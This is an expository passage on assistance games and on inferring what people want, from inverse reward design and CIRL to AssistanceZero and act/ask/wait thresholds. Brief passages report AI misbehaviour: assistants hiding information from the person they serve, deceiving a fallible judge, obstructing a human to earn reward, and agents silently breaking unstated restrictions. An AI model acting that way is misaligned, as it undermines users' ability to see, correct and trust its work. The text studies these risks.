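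The model could not resolve one remaining ambiguity. When someone says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", she may like JetBlue, or she may be using the name to identify a flight she wants for other reasons. An instruction-following assistant books the same flight either way, but an assistant that infers preferences could mistake the name for a preference and keep booking JetBlue for someone who doesn't care which airline she flies with.

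Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked when people give orders and when they explain what they value. In their example, a guide advising tourists who are picking mushrooms can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "blue mushrooms are bad". The instruction is ideal for the patch in front of the tourist, but in a patch without that mushroom, a tourist who takes it literally learns nothing from it and picks at random. The description may be less exact for the current patch, but it applies to every patch.

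The better choice depends on the *horizon* H, the number of patches that the tourist will visit on the strength of this one message. The researchers give each message a value of

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches.

In simulations, instructions earned more at short horizons and descriptions earned more at long ones. Each of 99 participants advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from menus. They followed the same pattern, mostly giving instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to those who would visit two or four.

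A listener can use this pattern to infer how far ahead the speaker is thinking. An instruction suggests that she is thinking about the present choice, so the listener should be careful about generalizing from it, while a description suggests that she expects the listener to act alone for a while. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that inferred the speaker's horizon and values together, and compared how well it and other listeners would do in future patches. The listener that inferred both earned an average of 0.94, against 0.79 for a literal listener and 0.83 and 0.91 for two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon.

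The researchers conclude that following instructions may be the best design when an assistant does not need to act independently. The argument for inferring people's goals grows stronger the longer an assistant works without supervision.

### When the instruction is a reward function

Designers often give a machine its goal as a written reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the assistant should treat even this as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, and it is informative only about those.

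In one example, Alice gives a robot a reward function that favors reaching a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so she doesn't think about lava. When the robot encounters lava, it drives in because the reward function, taken literally, gives it no reason not to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice chose her reward function because it produces good behavior in the environment she had in mind. If θ is what she really values, then

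P(written reward | θ) ∝ exp(θ · φ̃/β),

where φ̃ describes the robot's average behavior when it follows the written reward in that environment: so much time on dirt, so much on grass. (They too multiply by β.) The environment contained no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice wrote. Her true opinion of lava has no effect on the formula, and the robot's posterior about lava is the same as its prior. It has learned that Alice prefers dirt to grass, and that it doesn't know what she thinks of lava.

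This is how a pragmatic listener reasons, with the designer as the speaker. According to a follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot has to know the reward the designer wrote, the others she could have written, and the behavior each would have produced.

If the robot thought lava equally likely to be good or bad, the two possibilities would cancel out and it would treat lava as neutral, so uncertainty alone would not keep it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible reward functions from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. In small simulated worlds, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and the designer had given it no way to recognize lava. The advantage was harder to achieve when the robot first sorted everything it saw into dirt, grass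 or target, because it could then mistake lava for one of them.

The same method protects against some loopholes. In another test, two sensors always gave matching readings during design, but one of them later registered lava as the target. The reward Alice wrote relied on only one sensor. The robot inferred that she could just as well have used the other, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized.

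A robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its owner would love, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also needs the robot to consider the true reward function, or something close to it, as a possibility. And it treats the designer's errors as random, though real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

### Hints that nobody gave

Pragmatic inference depends on the speaker choosing her words or actions with the listener in mind. If she did not, the listener infers meaning she did not intend. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined how much harm this mistake does.

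A *literal* person just pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* person also acts to show a robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. Both robots infer goals from behavior, even the one called literal.

Suppose a robot assigns a 50% chance to walking on the grass being forbidden, then sees a woman take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that she would take either route equally often if grass were allowed, so it becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot assumes that she would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If she was simply walking to work and not trying to show the robot anything, that certainty is unjustified.

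The opposite mistake is milder. A literal robot that watches a pedagogic person take the pavement is only 67% sure of something that she has made perfectly clear. Milli and Dragan proved that this holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, the four combinations are:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
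4. literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best possible partner for a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person, because otherwise she would not teach. And the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so the pedagogic robot cannot do better with that person.

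With real people, the pedagogic robot did worse than the theorem requires. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points. In half of the experiment, people were asked only to score well. In the other half, they were told that a learner would watch and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots had to infer which colors lost points. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

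Part of the reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When the researchers simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate, so people must also depart from the model in ways the study did not identify.

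Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's movements much better, but its inferences did not improve. They also constructed a small example in which a model that matches people's behavior exactly is worse at inferring their goals than an inaccurate one, because the inaccurate model happens to offset an error in the prior. Predicting behavior well is therefore weak evidence that an assistant understands people's goals.

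The listener that Sumers and colleagues built is a partial answer, because it infers from each message how far ahead the speaker was thinking instead of assuming it. *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, starts from the same problem in human conversation, where a listener who looks for hints is right only if the speaker also thought about how her words would come across. But an assistant that has just met someone has little evidence of whether they do this. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows in a related setting that a person and a robot with a shared code can learn as efficiently as possible, but that performance can become arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes her actions differently from how she intended.

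### How well language models understand requests

The assistants described so far use an explicit human model. Chatbots and coding agents instead rely on what they learned about people in training. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their puzzles to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time that could read images, it gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, close to a random guess. They suspected that it struggled with the map and with planning several steps ahead, so the result may be weak evidence of how well it understood language.

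Models have since become much better at recognizing what a sentence implies. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reported that some leading models came close to human performance on selected tests, while smaller ones often interpreted sentences literally. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. For example, a model might have to choose what a guest means by saying that the kitchen is a bit warm. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97.5% on English questions that researchers wrote for the purpose, and 86.4% on questions based on existing dialogue, much of it from films and television. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 57.4% and 40.2%.

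On questions from longer dialogues, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' mistakes than of the mistakes made by native speakers who took the same test. Prompting the models to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of their mistakes that were literal readings, while telling them to reason step by step, without mentioning the speaker, increased it slightly.

Choosing the right meaning from a list is easier than acting on a request that leaves things out. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated requirements, such as respecting someone's privacy. The models could discover these requirements by exploring a simulated environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

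*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured which omissions do the most harm. It took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the background information or the restrictions either ambiguous or missing. Five models from 2026, including two versions of GPT-5.6, attempted every variant in four software setups, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and received no reply. When the restrictions were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73.0 points.

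That last figure calls for caution, because the researchers judged agents by the original restrictions even when the request no longer mentioned them. No listener can infer a rule that neither the words nor the surroundings indicate. The pattern is still worrying, because users can't tell from a finished task that the agent broke a rule along the way.

Coding agents also guess when they don't know what a request refers to. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on vague instructions for managing software systems, using 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous. They responded only weakly to cues about how much an action could affect. An assistant that minimized expected cost, as CLIPS does, would become more cautious as the possible damage grew.

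## Assistance games

The methods described so far take a person's behavior as given and infer what it reveals. An *assistance game* treats her behavior as part of the problem to be solved. She and the assistant are two players who share one reward, which depends on parameters θ that only she knows. She therefore has a reason to show the assistant what she wants, and the assistant has a reason to find out.

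### The rules

The game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the possible values of θ
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive
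- P₀, the probabilities of each starting state and θ
- γ, a discount on later rewards

Chance first picks a state and a θ. The person sees both and the robot sees only the state, though both players know P₀. At every step they each choose an action and see what the other did. Both try to maximize the expected value of

Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), summed over all steps t.

The robot's choices can depend on every state and action it has seen, but not on the rewards, which would give θ away.

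The shared reward lets the robot learn that a woman wants coffee without wanting coffee for itself. The state records who has a cup. If θ means that the woman wants coffee, R depends on whether she has a cup, not on whether the robot does.

Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees. Unlike an employee, the robot in this game has no wishes of its own, so anything it does against the person's interests comes from not knowing θ. The robot's lack of wishes is an assumption about how it was built, and the game provides no method for building such a robot.

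*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model with most of the same parts. In its *hidden-goal* problem, a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant sees everything except the goal and may do nothing on its turn.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the assistant's best plan is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case. Their proof relies on an unusual person whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They therefore also studied an easier version of the problem, in which the person is competent on her own and the assistant can only offer to help with her next action. She accepts the offer if it suits her goal and otherwise ignores it without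 penalty.

In that version, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as possible. Its expected loss relative to an assistant that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. If a user is equally likely to want any of 1,024 folders, the entropy is 10 bits, so the assistant misses at most about ten chances to help on average.

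The hidden-goal model treats the person as part of the environment: her way of acting is fixed, and the assistant adapts to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead let her choose how to act, knowing that the robot is watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than she would by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't represent this teaching or questioning, because it assumes that she acts as if she were alone.

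### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two of whichever item she prefers. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are worth the same.

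The robot expects this. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The reward is linear in θ and the robot will learn nothing more, so it can act as if θ were 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5. Ninety of one kind would be worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

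Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 | 90 staples | 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 0.49 + 0.51 = 1 | 50 of each | 50 × 1 = 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own move by making one of each, and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The robot wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes what she wants.

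If the human makes one of each, the total is 51, and if she makes two staples, it is 92(1 − θ). Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. A human who teaches optimally makes one of each when θ is between these two values. The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that she is teaching, so neither player can do better by switching strategy.

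The benefit is small here. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people in this game have a clear preference and would make the same items anyway. But without teaching, the robot almost never learns more than which item the person prefers, however carefully she chooses. *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton thesis (Lazarski, 2026), proves that a limit of this kind applies generally. If the person acts in isolation and the robot only watches, what the robot can infer is limited even when the person is perfectly rational, and teaching removes that limit.

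Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid. A person steered a robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random place and moved by itself. When the person was only trying to score well, they went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A person who was teaching visited both high-scoring areas. Over 500 random sets of reward parameters, the robot lost less reward when the person had been teaching.

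The robot learned best when it assumed a moderate noise level β. With a very high β, it learned nothing from her movements. With β near zero, it expected a perfect route, and many values of θ have the same perfect route, so it could not tell those values apart. The teachers were simulated and knew how the robot learned. There is reason to expect less from real teachers, because in the experiment that Milli and Dragan analyzed, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach.

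### Solving the game

Finding the best strategies for two players who know different things is NEXP-complete in general, and algorithms for it can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is easier, because the only private information is θ, which never changes. They convert the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

The conversion uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. She takes the action listed for her own θ. The coordinator knows the rule, so her action reveals something about θ, and the coordinator updates the posterior. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only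 the current state and its posterior over θ.

This still takes a lot of computation. If θ has 100 possible values and the person has three actions, the coordinator chooses among 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) rules at every step.

The conversion also assumes that the players agree on their strategies in advance, and more than one agreement may work. Suppose the paperclip robot used a reversed code, making 90 paperclips when the person made two staples and 90 staples when she made two paperclips. Someone who wants only staples would then make two paperclips and receive 90 staples, almost as good as the 92 she gets with the natural code. But if she uses the natural code and the robot uses the reversed one, she ends up with two staples and 90 paperclips she doesn't want.

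Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work. They write that programming both players to follow one plan is clearly infeasible, although the plan might help train people to be better teachers.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, address both the computation and the coordination, in a different version of the game. The person and the assistant play many short rounds. In each round she sees her current θ and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Her θ can change from round to round, and the assistant sees the reward after each one. To measure how well the two learn to work together, the researchers define *assistance regret*:

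α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward earned).

Here α is the fraction of the best possible result that the players try to match. The paper gives one learning algorithm for the person and another for the assistant. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero, so the pair eventually achieves at least 63% of the result that the best strategies would have produced. Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new strategy through a series of actions, the regret grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

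There are too many possible strategy pairs for the algorithms to check them all. Instead, they treat the assistant's strategy as a menu that matches each action the person might take with a response, and she picks the combination that best suits her θ. The more good combinations a menu already has, the less another one adds. This property, called *submodularity*, lets the algorithms find a fairly good menu quickly.

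To coordinate, the person works out a plan for both players, follows her part of it, and rarely changes it. The assistant learns by trial and error which response to each of her actions earns the most reward, and adjusts when she changes the plan. It doesn't need to know the rules of the game or estimate θ.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists doubt. The limit applies to the hardest games, and an assistant may do much better in an ordinary one.

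The guarantee barely applies to ordinary users, because it requires the person to run her half of the algorithm. It also requires the assistant to see how satisfied she really is after every round, while a real assistant sees at most a rating or a reaction. Her preferences may change, but the sequence of changes must be fixed before the first round. The researchers show that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences can depend on what happened earlier, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant that changes what people want.

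*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) drops the requirement that the helper sees the reward. Its algorithm provably reaches optimal strategies through repeated interaction, without inferring the other player's objective. Along with the trial-and-error assistant, this shows that an assistant can sometimes learn to help without inferring a goal. But the assistant needs to repeat the interaction many times, and a person may ask it to delete a file only once.

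### Learning what someone wants while helping

Another way to build an assistant, called *reward learning*, is to learn a reward function first and optimize it afterwards. In the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the chatbot to score well on that model.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares reward learning with assistance games. In reward learning, one process learns the reward and another acts on it. In an assistance game, a single strategy does both, so it can account for how its actions will affect what it learns and how later learning could change its actions.

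In their main example, a robot has to bake a pie while the person who will eat it is at work. It does not know which filling she wants and can't reach her. A robot in an assistance game makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she gets home. It may never ask about some of her other preferences, such as how she likes to dispose of spoiled food, which matters only if the ingredients have gone bad.

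To illustrate with invented times, suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and she comes home at six. A robot that has to finish learning before it starts would have the pie ready at eight. A robot that started early on its best guess could have a pie ready at six, but with three equally likely fillings it would make the wrong one two times in three. The assistance robot makes the crust before she arrives, then learns which filling she wants, and has the right pie ready at seven.

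A reward learner could recover some of this advantage by alternating between learning and acting. It would still need a way to decide when to switch, and the assistance game provides one, because a question's value in the game depends on how much the answer would improve the result. But keeping the two stages separate lets designers inspect and test a learned reward function before anything acts on it, whereas an assistant that learns as it goes is already acting on a provisional estimate.

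Shah, Freire and colleagues also proved that if the designer fixes the human model in advance, finding the best assistant becomes an ordinary single-player POMDP, which makes assistance games more practical. This removes the coordination problem within the model, but the assistant is only as good as the designer's account of how people behave.

### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant in a much larger world based on the video game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the person's plan for it. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each block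 correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the points. An untrained assistant mostly puts blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did a little better when the researchers gave it points only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing the right ones, but it still built only 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it might then gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. A shared reward doesn't create this incentive.

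AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates predicting what the person wants from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on the person and the reward depends on θ. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with four outputs:

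1. how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
2. how much reward to expect from here on
3. how likely each type of block is at each position in the finished house
4. what the person will probably do next

To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures. In each one, it picks its own action, draws a human action from the network's predictions, and works out how the world would change. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the person might want. The results then train the network to recognize good actions, and the cycle repeats.

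Checking every possible goal, as CLIPS did in the gem puzzles, would be infeasible with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. AssistanceZero instead predicts the block at each position separately. This is enough because the score is a sum over blocks, so the assistant can earn points on the foundation before it can predict the roof.

AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house when working with a simulated person. The person placed or removed blocks 158 times, compared with 200 when building alone, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, so the search was useful for training but not needed afterward.

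The simulated person in that test was one possible human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, using recordings of five people who built houses in 18 sessions, nine of them with a human assistant. The table shows the best imitation models alongside the two that maximize reward. Prediction error is higher when a model assigns a low probability to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
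|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate noisy rationality | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward maximizing with search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of real players | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

Noisy rationality was by far the worst at predicting what people did, and its simulated builder worked much too fast. The pure imitation model predicted people best, but its small errors accumulated and it often left houses unfinished. Combining imitation with search predicted people almost as well and gave a realistic pace. It also produced the assistants that worked best with the other simulated people, while the two reward-maximizing models produced the worst. The model that predicted behavior most accurately was not the most useful one for building an assistant, as Milli and Dragan also found with people's movements.

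Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like existing AI products. One learned to predict the builder's next action, much as a coding tool completes a programmer's line. Another was further trained to imitate an expert human assistant. These assistants each built at most about 3% of the house and saved a simulated builder 4 or 5 actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 66.

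The last test used 16 real people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. They did not know which assistant they had. On average, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1, and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

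Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others as well. It treated her action as evidence of how high the wall should be, although nobody had programmed it to do so. An instruction-following assistant would have taken the same action as a decision about one block. AssistanceZero's generalization would have been a nuisance if she had broken the block to make a window, but in this game she could have put the others back in a few moves.

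### What the building game leaves open for language assistants

The study does not show that assistance games would produce better chatbots than current training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people usually judge single responses, and the researchers saw no sensible way to judge whether moving left was more helpful than moving up.

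Building a house from a plan is also unusually well defined. The builder could see the target house as a transparent outline in the game, and her goal never changed. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a difficult letter may not know what she wants to say until she reads a draft. During training, the computer also had the finished house to compare against, so it could score every block. No comparable plan exists for a good letter, and a letter's quality is not the sum of the quality of its sentences. The houses came from one collection, so the assistant could learn what houses usually look like, while a chatbot receives requests of every kind. The players communicated only by building, so the study did not test whether an assistant can ask a good question.

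Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. For θ, they suggest a large collection of written descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play a person with one of these tasks, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests the finished program must pass.

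They expect such an assistant to ask more questions, because it would earn its reward over a whole conversation and start out unsure of the task. They also expect less deception, because the reward comes from a judge with access to the real task, not from the user. If some of the coding tests were hidden from the simulated user, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

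These advantages depend on the two other language models, the simulated user and the judge. If the simulated user explains things more clearly or patiently than real people do, the assistant will learn to expect this from everyone. In the house-building results, assistants trained with unrealistic human models helped other simulated people less, which suggests that the choice of model matters. If the judge can be fooled, the assistant again has an incentive to deceive. A written task description is also only a stated wish. The assistant would learn to work out what the description says from a conversation, which is useful, but it would not learn to notice when the description leaves out something the person cares about.

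An assistant that shares a person's reward may still hide information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games in which each player sees only part of the situation in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They proved that even the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person can see. One reason is that her reaction to having less information may reveal her preferences.

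Some researchers avoid estimating θ altogether. One example, listed in Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, is *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, in which a language model learns to increase how much a person can influence what happens next, whatever her goal is. This avoids wrong guesses about her goal, but an assistant that only keeps her options open may help her less when her goal is obvious.

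### Several people with different goals

An assistant in a family or a company serves several people, who may want different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this case as a possible extension of their game. The extension changes the game considerably, because the players no longer share one reward and a person may gain by misleading the robot.

Suppose that the robot in the office supplies example now works for two people and maximizes the sum of their rewards. Ann likes paperclips and staples equally, so her θ is 0.5. Ben prefers staples, and his θ is 0.25. Each person makes two items first, and the robot assumes that they are acting honestly and alone. Ann makes one of each and Ben makes two staples, so the robot infers both values of θ correctly. Ninety staples are worth 45 to Ann and 67.5 to Ben, a total of 112.5. Fifty paperclips and fifty staples would be worth 50 to each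 person, a total of 100, so the robot makes the ninety staples.

Ann would rather have 50 of each. If she makes two paperclips instead, the robot infers that her θ is 0.75. It now calculates that 90 of either kind would have a total value of only 90, so it makes 50 of each. Ann gains 5 and Ben loses 17.5. She loses nothing by the deception, because any two items are worth the same to her.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this problem and point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to it. Under one of these theorems, any voting rule that picks a single winner from three or more options sometimes rewards people for voting dishonestly, unless one voter decides everything. Behavior has an advantage over a ballot, because someone who pretends to want something may have to live with it. They examine how far this discourages people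 from misleading the robot. In the example, it would deter Ann less than it would deter someone who strongly preferred staples.

Even if everyone is honest, adding up their rewards requires a common scale, and behavior doesn't provide one. As the kettle example showed, a robot cannot tell a strong preference with frequent mistakes from a weak preference with few. With one person, this mainly affects how quickly the robot becomes confident, but with two people it can affect who gets their way. If Ann always picks the item she prefers and Ben often picks the wrong one by mistake, a robot that assumes they are equally error-prone will conclude that Ann cares more and give her wishes more weight when they conflict with Ben's.

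## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

An assistant that knows roughly what someone wants must still decide what to do. In the kitchen example, the robot waited until it was 95% sure that the woman wanted tea before it switched on the kettle. If it can only act or do nothing, that threshold makes sense when the harm of boiling an unwanted kettle is 19 times the benefit of boiling a wanted one. That ratio seems implausible for a kettle, though it may be right for deleting a file. The robot could also ask the woman whether she wants tea.

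### Expected value with three options

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) worked out how software can choose whether to act, ask or wait. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz argued that software should act unasked only if the expected result is better for the user than doing nothing.

Suppose an email program opens a message that mentions lunch on Thursday, and *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment in her calendar. The program may create one or not, and she may want one or not, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has a value *u* to her:

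Expected value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Expected value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

These are two straight lines when plotted against p. Waiting is better when p is near 0 and acting when p is near 1, so the lines cross in between. If wanted help leaves her *b* better off than no help, and unwanted help leaves her *h* worse off, the lines cross at p = h/(b + h).

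Asking adds a third line. Asking first is slightly worse than acting if she wants the thing done, but usually much better if she doesn't. As p rises, the best choice therefore tends to change from waiting to asking to acting.

To put invented numbers on this, say that wanted help is worth 10, unwanted help costs 20, a question costs 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the program asks, the user answers correctly and it does as she says. The expected values are then

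- acting: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- asking: 10p − 2
- waiting: 0

| Probability that help is wanted | Acting | Asking | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The program waits when p is below 0.2, because asking beats waiting only when 10p is more than 2. It acts when p is above 0.9, because acting beats asking only when 30p − 20 is more than 10p − 2. Between those values, it asks. If it could not ask, it would wait when p is between 0.2 and 0.67 and act when p is between 0.67 and 0.9.

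If *c* is the cost of a question, the general thresholds are

- ask rather than wait when p > c/b
- act rather than ask when p > 1 − c/h

Neither waiting nor asking risks the harm *h*, so *h* does not affect the first threshold. The second does not depend on the benefit *b*, because the user gets the help she wants whether the assistant asks first or just acts.

Asking a question can also spare an assistant from overruling someone. In the first key example, the assistant believed that the player often misspoke, so when she asked for the red key, it was still about 77% sure that she needed the blue one and brought her the blue one. The right key was worth 3 to her, so bringing the blue one had an expected value of about 2.3. Asking "Did you mean the blue key?" would have been better than bringing either key if the question reduced the value to her by less than about 0.7.

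### How the thresholds move

| Situation | Harm of unwanted help | Cost of a question | Waits below | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Harm is hard to undo | 200 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Questions are tiresome | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 200 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| Questions are very tiresome | 20 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Harm is trivial | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

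When the two thresholds are equal, the assistant never asks. This happens once the penalty for asking a question exceeds bh/(b + h), which is about 6.7 in the original example. It also happens when fixing a mistake is less trouble than checking first. That was true of most spelling corrections by DWIM, the typing corrector, but not of the deletion in the Jargon File story.

If the harm becomes ten times worse, the assistant can tolerate only a tenth of the risk of being wrong. It acts despite a 10% chance that the user does not want its help when the harm is 20, a 1% chance when the harm is 200, and a 0.1% chance when the harm is 2,000. The rule never forbids an action outright, so an assistant that is sure enough will delete the files without asking.

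The rule is therefore only as safe as the assistant's probabilities, and the highest ones are the hardest to check. Testing whether an assistant is right 99.9% of the time when it claims to be would take thousands of comparable decisions. The kitchen robot's decision, for example, depends on how often it assumes the woman makes mistakes. After three actions, it is 99.8% sure of tea if it assumes she seldom makes them, so under the original thresholds it acts. If it assumes she makes many, it is only 82% sure, so it asks. A designer who does not trust such figures may prefer to require the assistant to ask before doing anything irreversible, however sure it is.

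The user's circumstances matter too. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when she is concentrating, and less when her screen is too large for a stray window to cover. If she is in a hurry, missing help that she wanted may be worse than usual. Suppose we rate that harm at 10 instead of 0. The program then asks when p is above 0.1 instead of 0.2, but it still acts without asking only when p reaches 0.9.

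The example assumed that she always answers. If she answers only half the time, and the program does nothing when she doesn't answer, the value of asking falls to 5p − 2. The program now asks only between p = 0.4 and p = 0.72, and above that it acts without asking. An assistant whose user ignores its questions therefore has a reason to act on weaker evidence. That may be right if she ignores them because they annoy her, but not if she is away from her desk.

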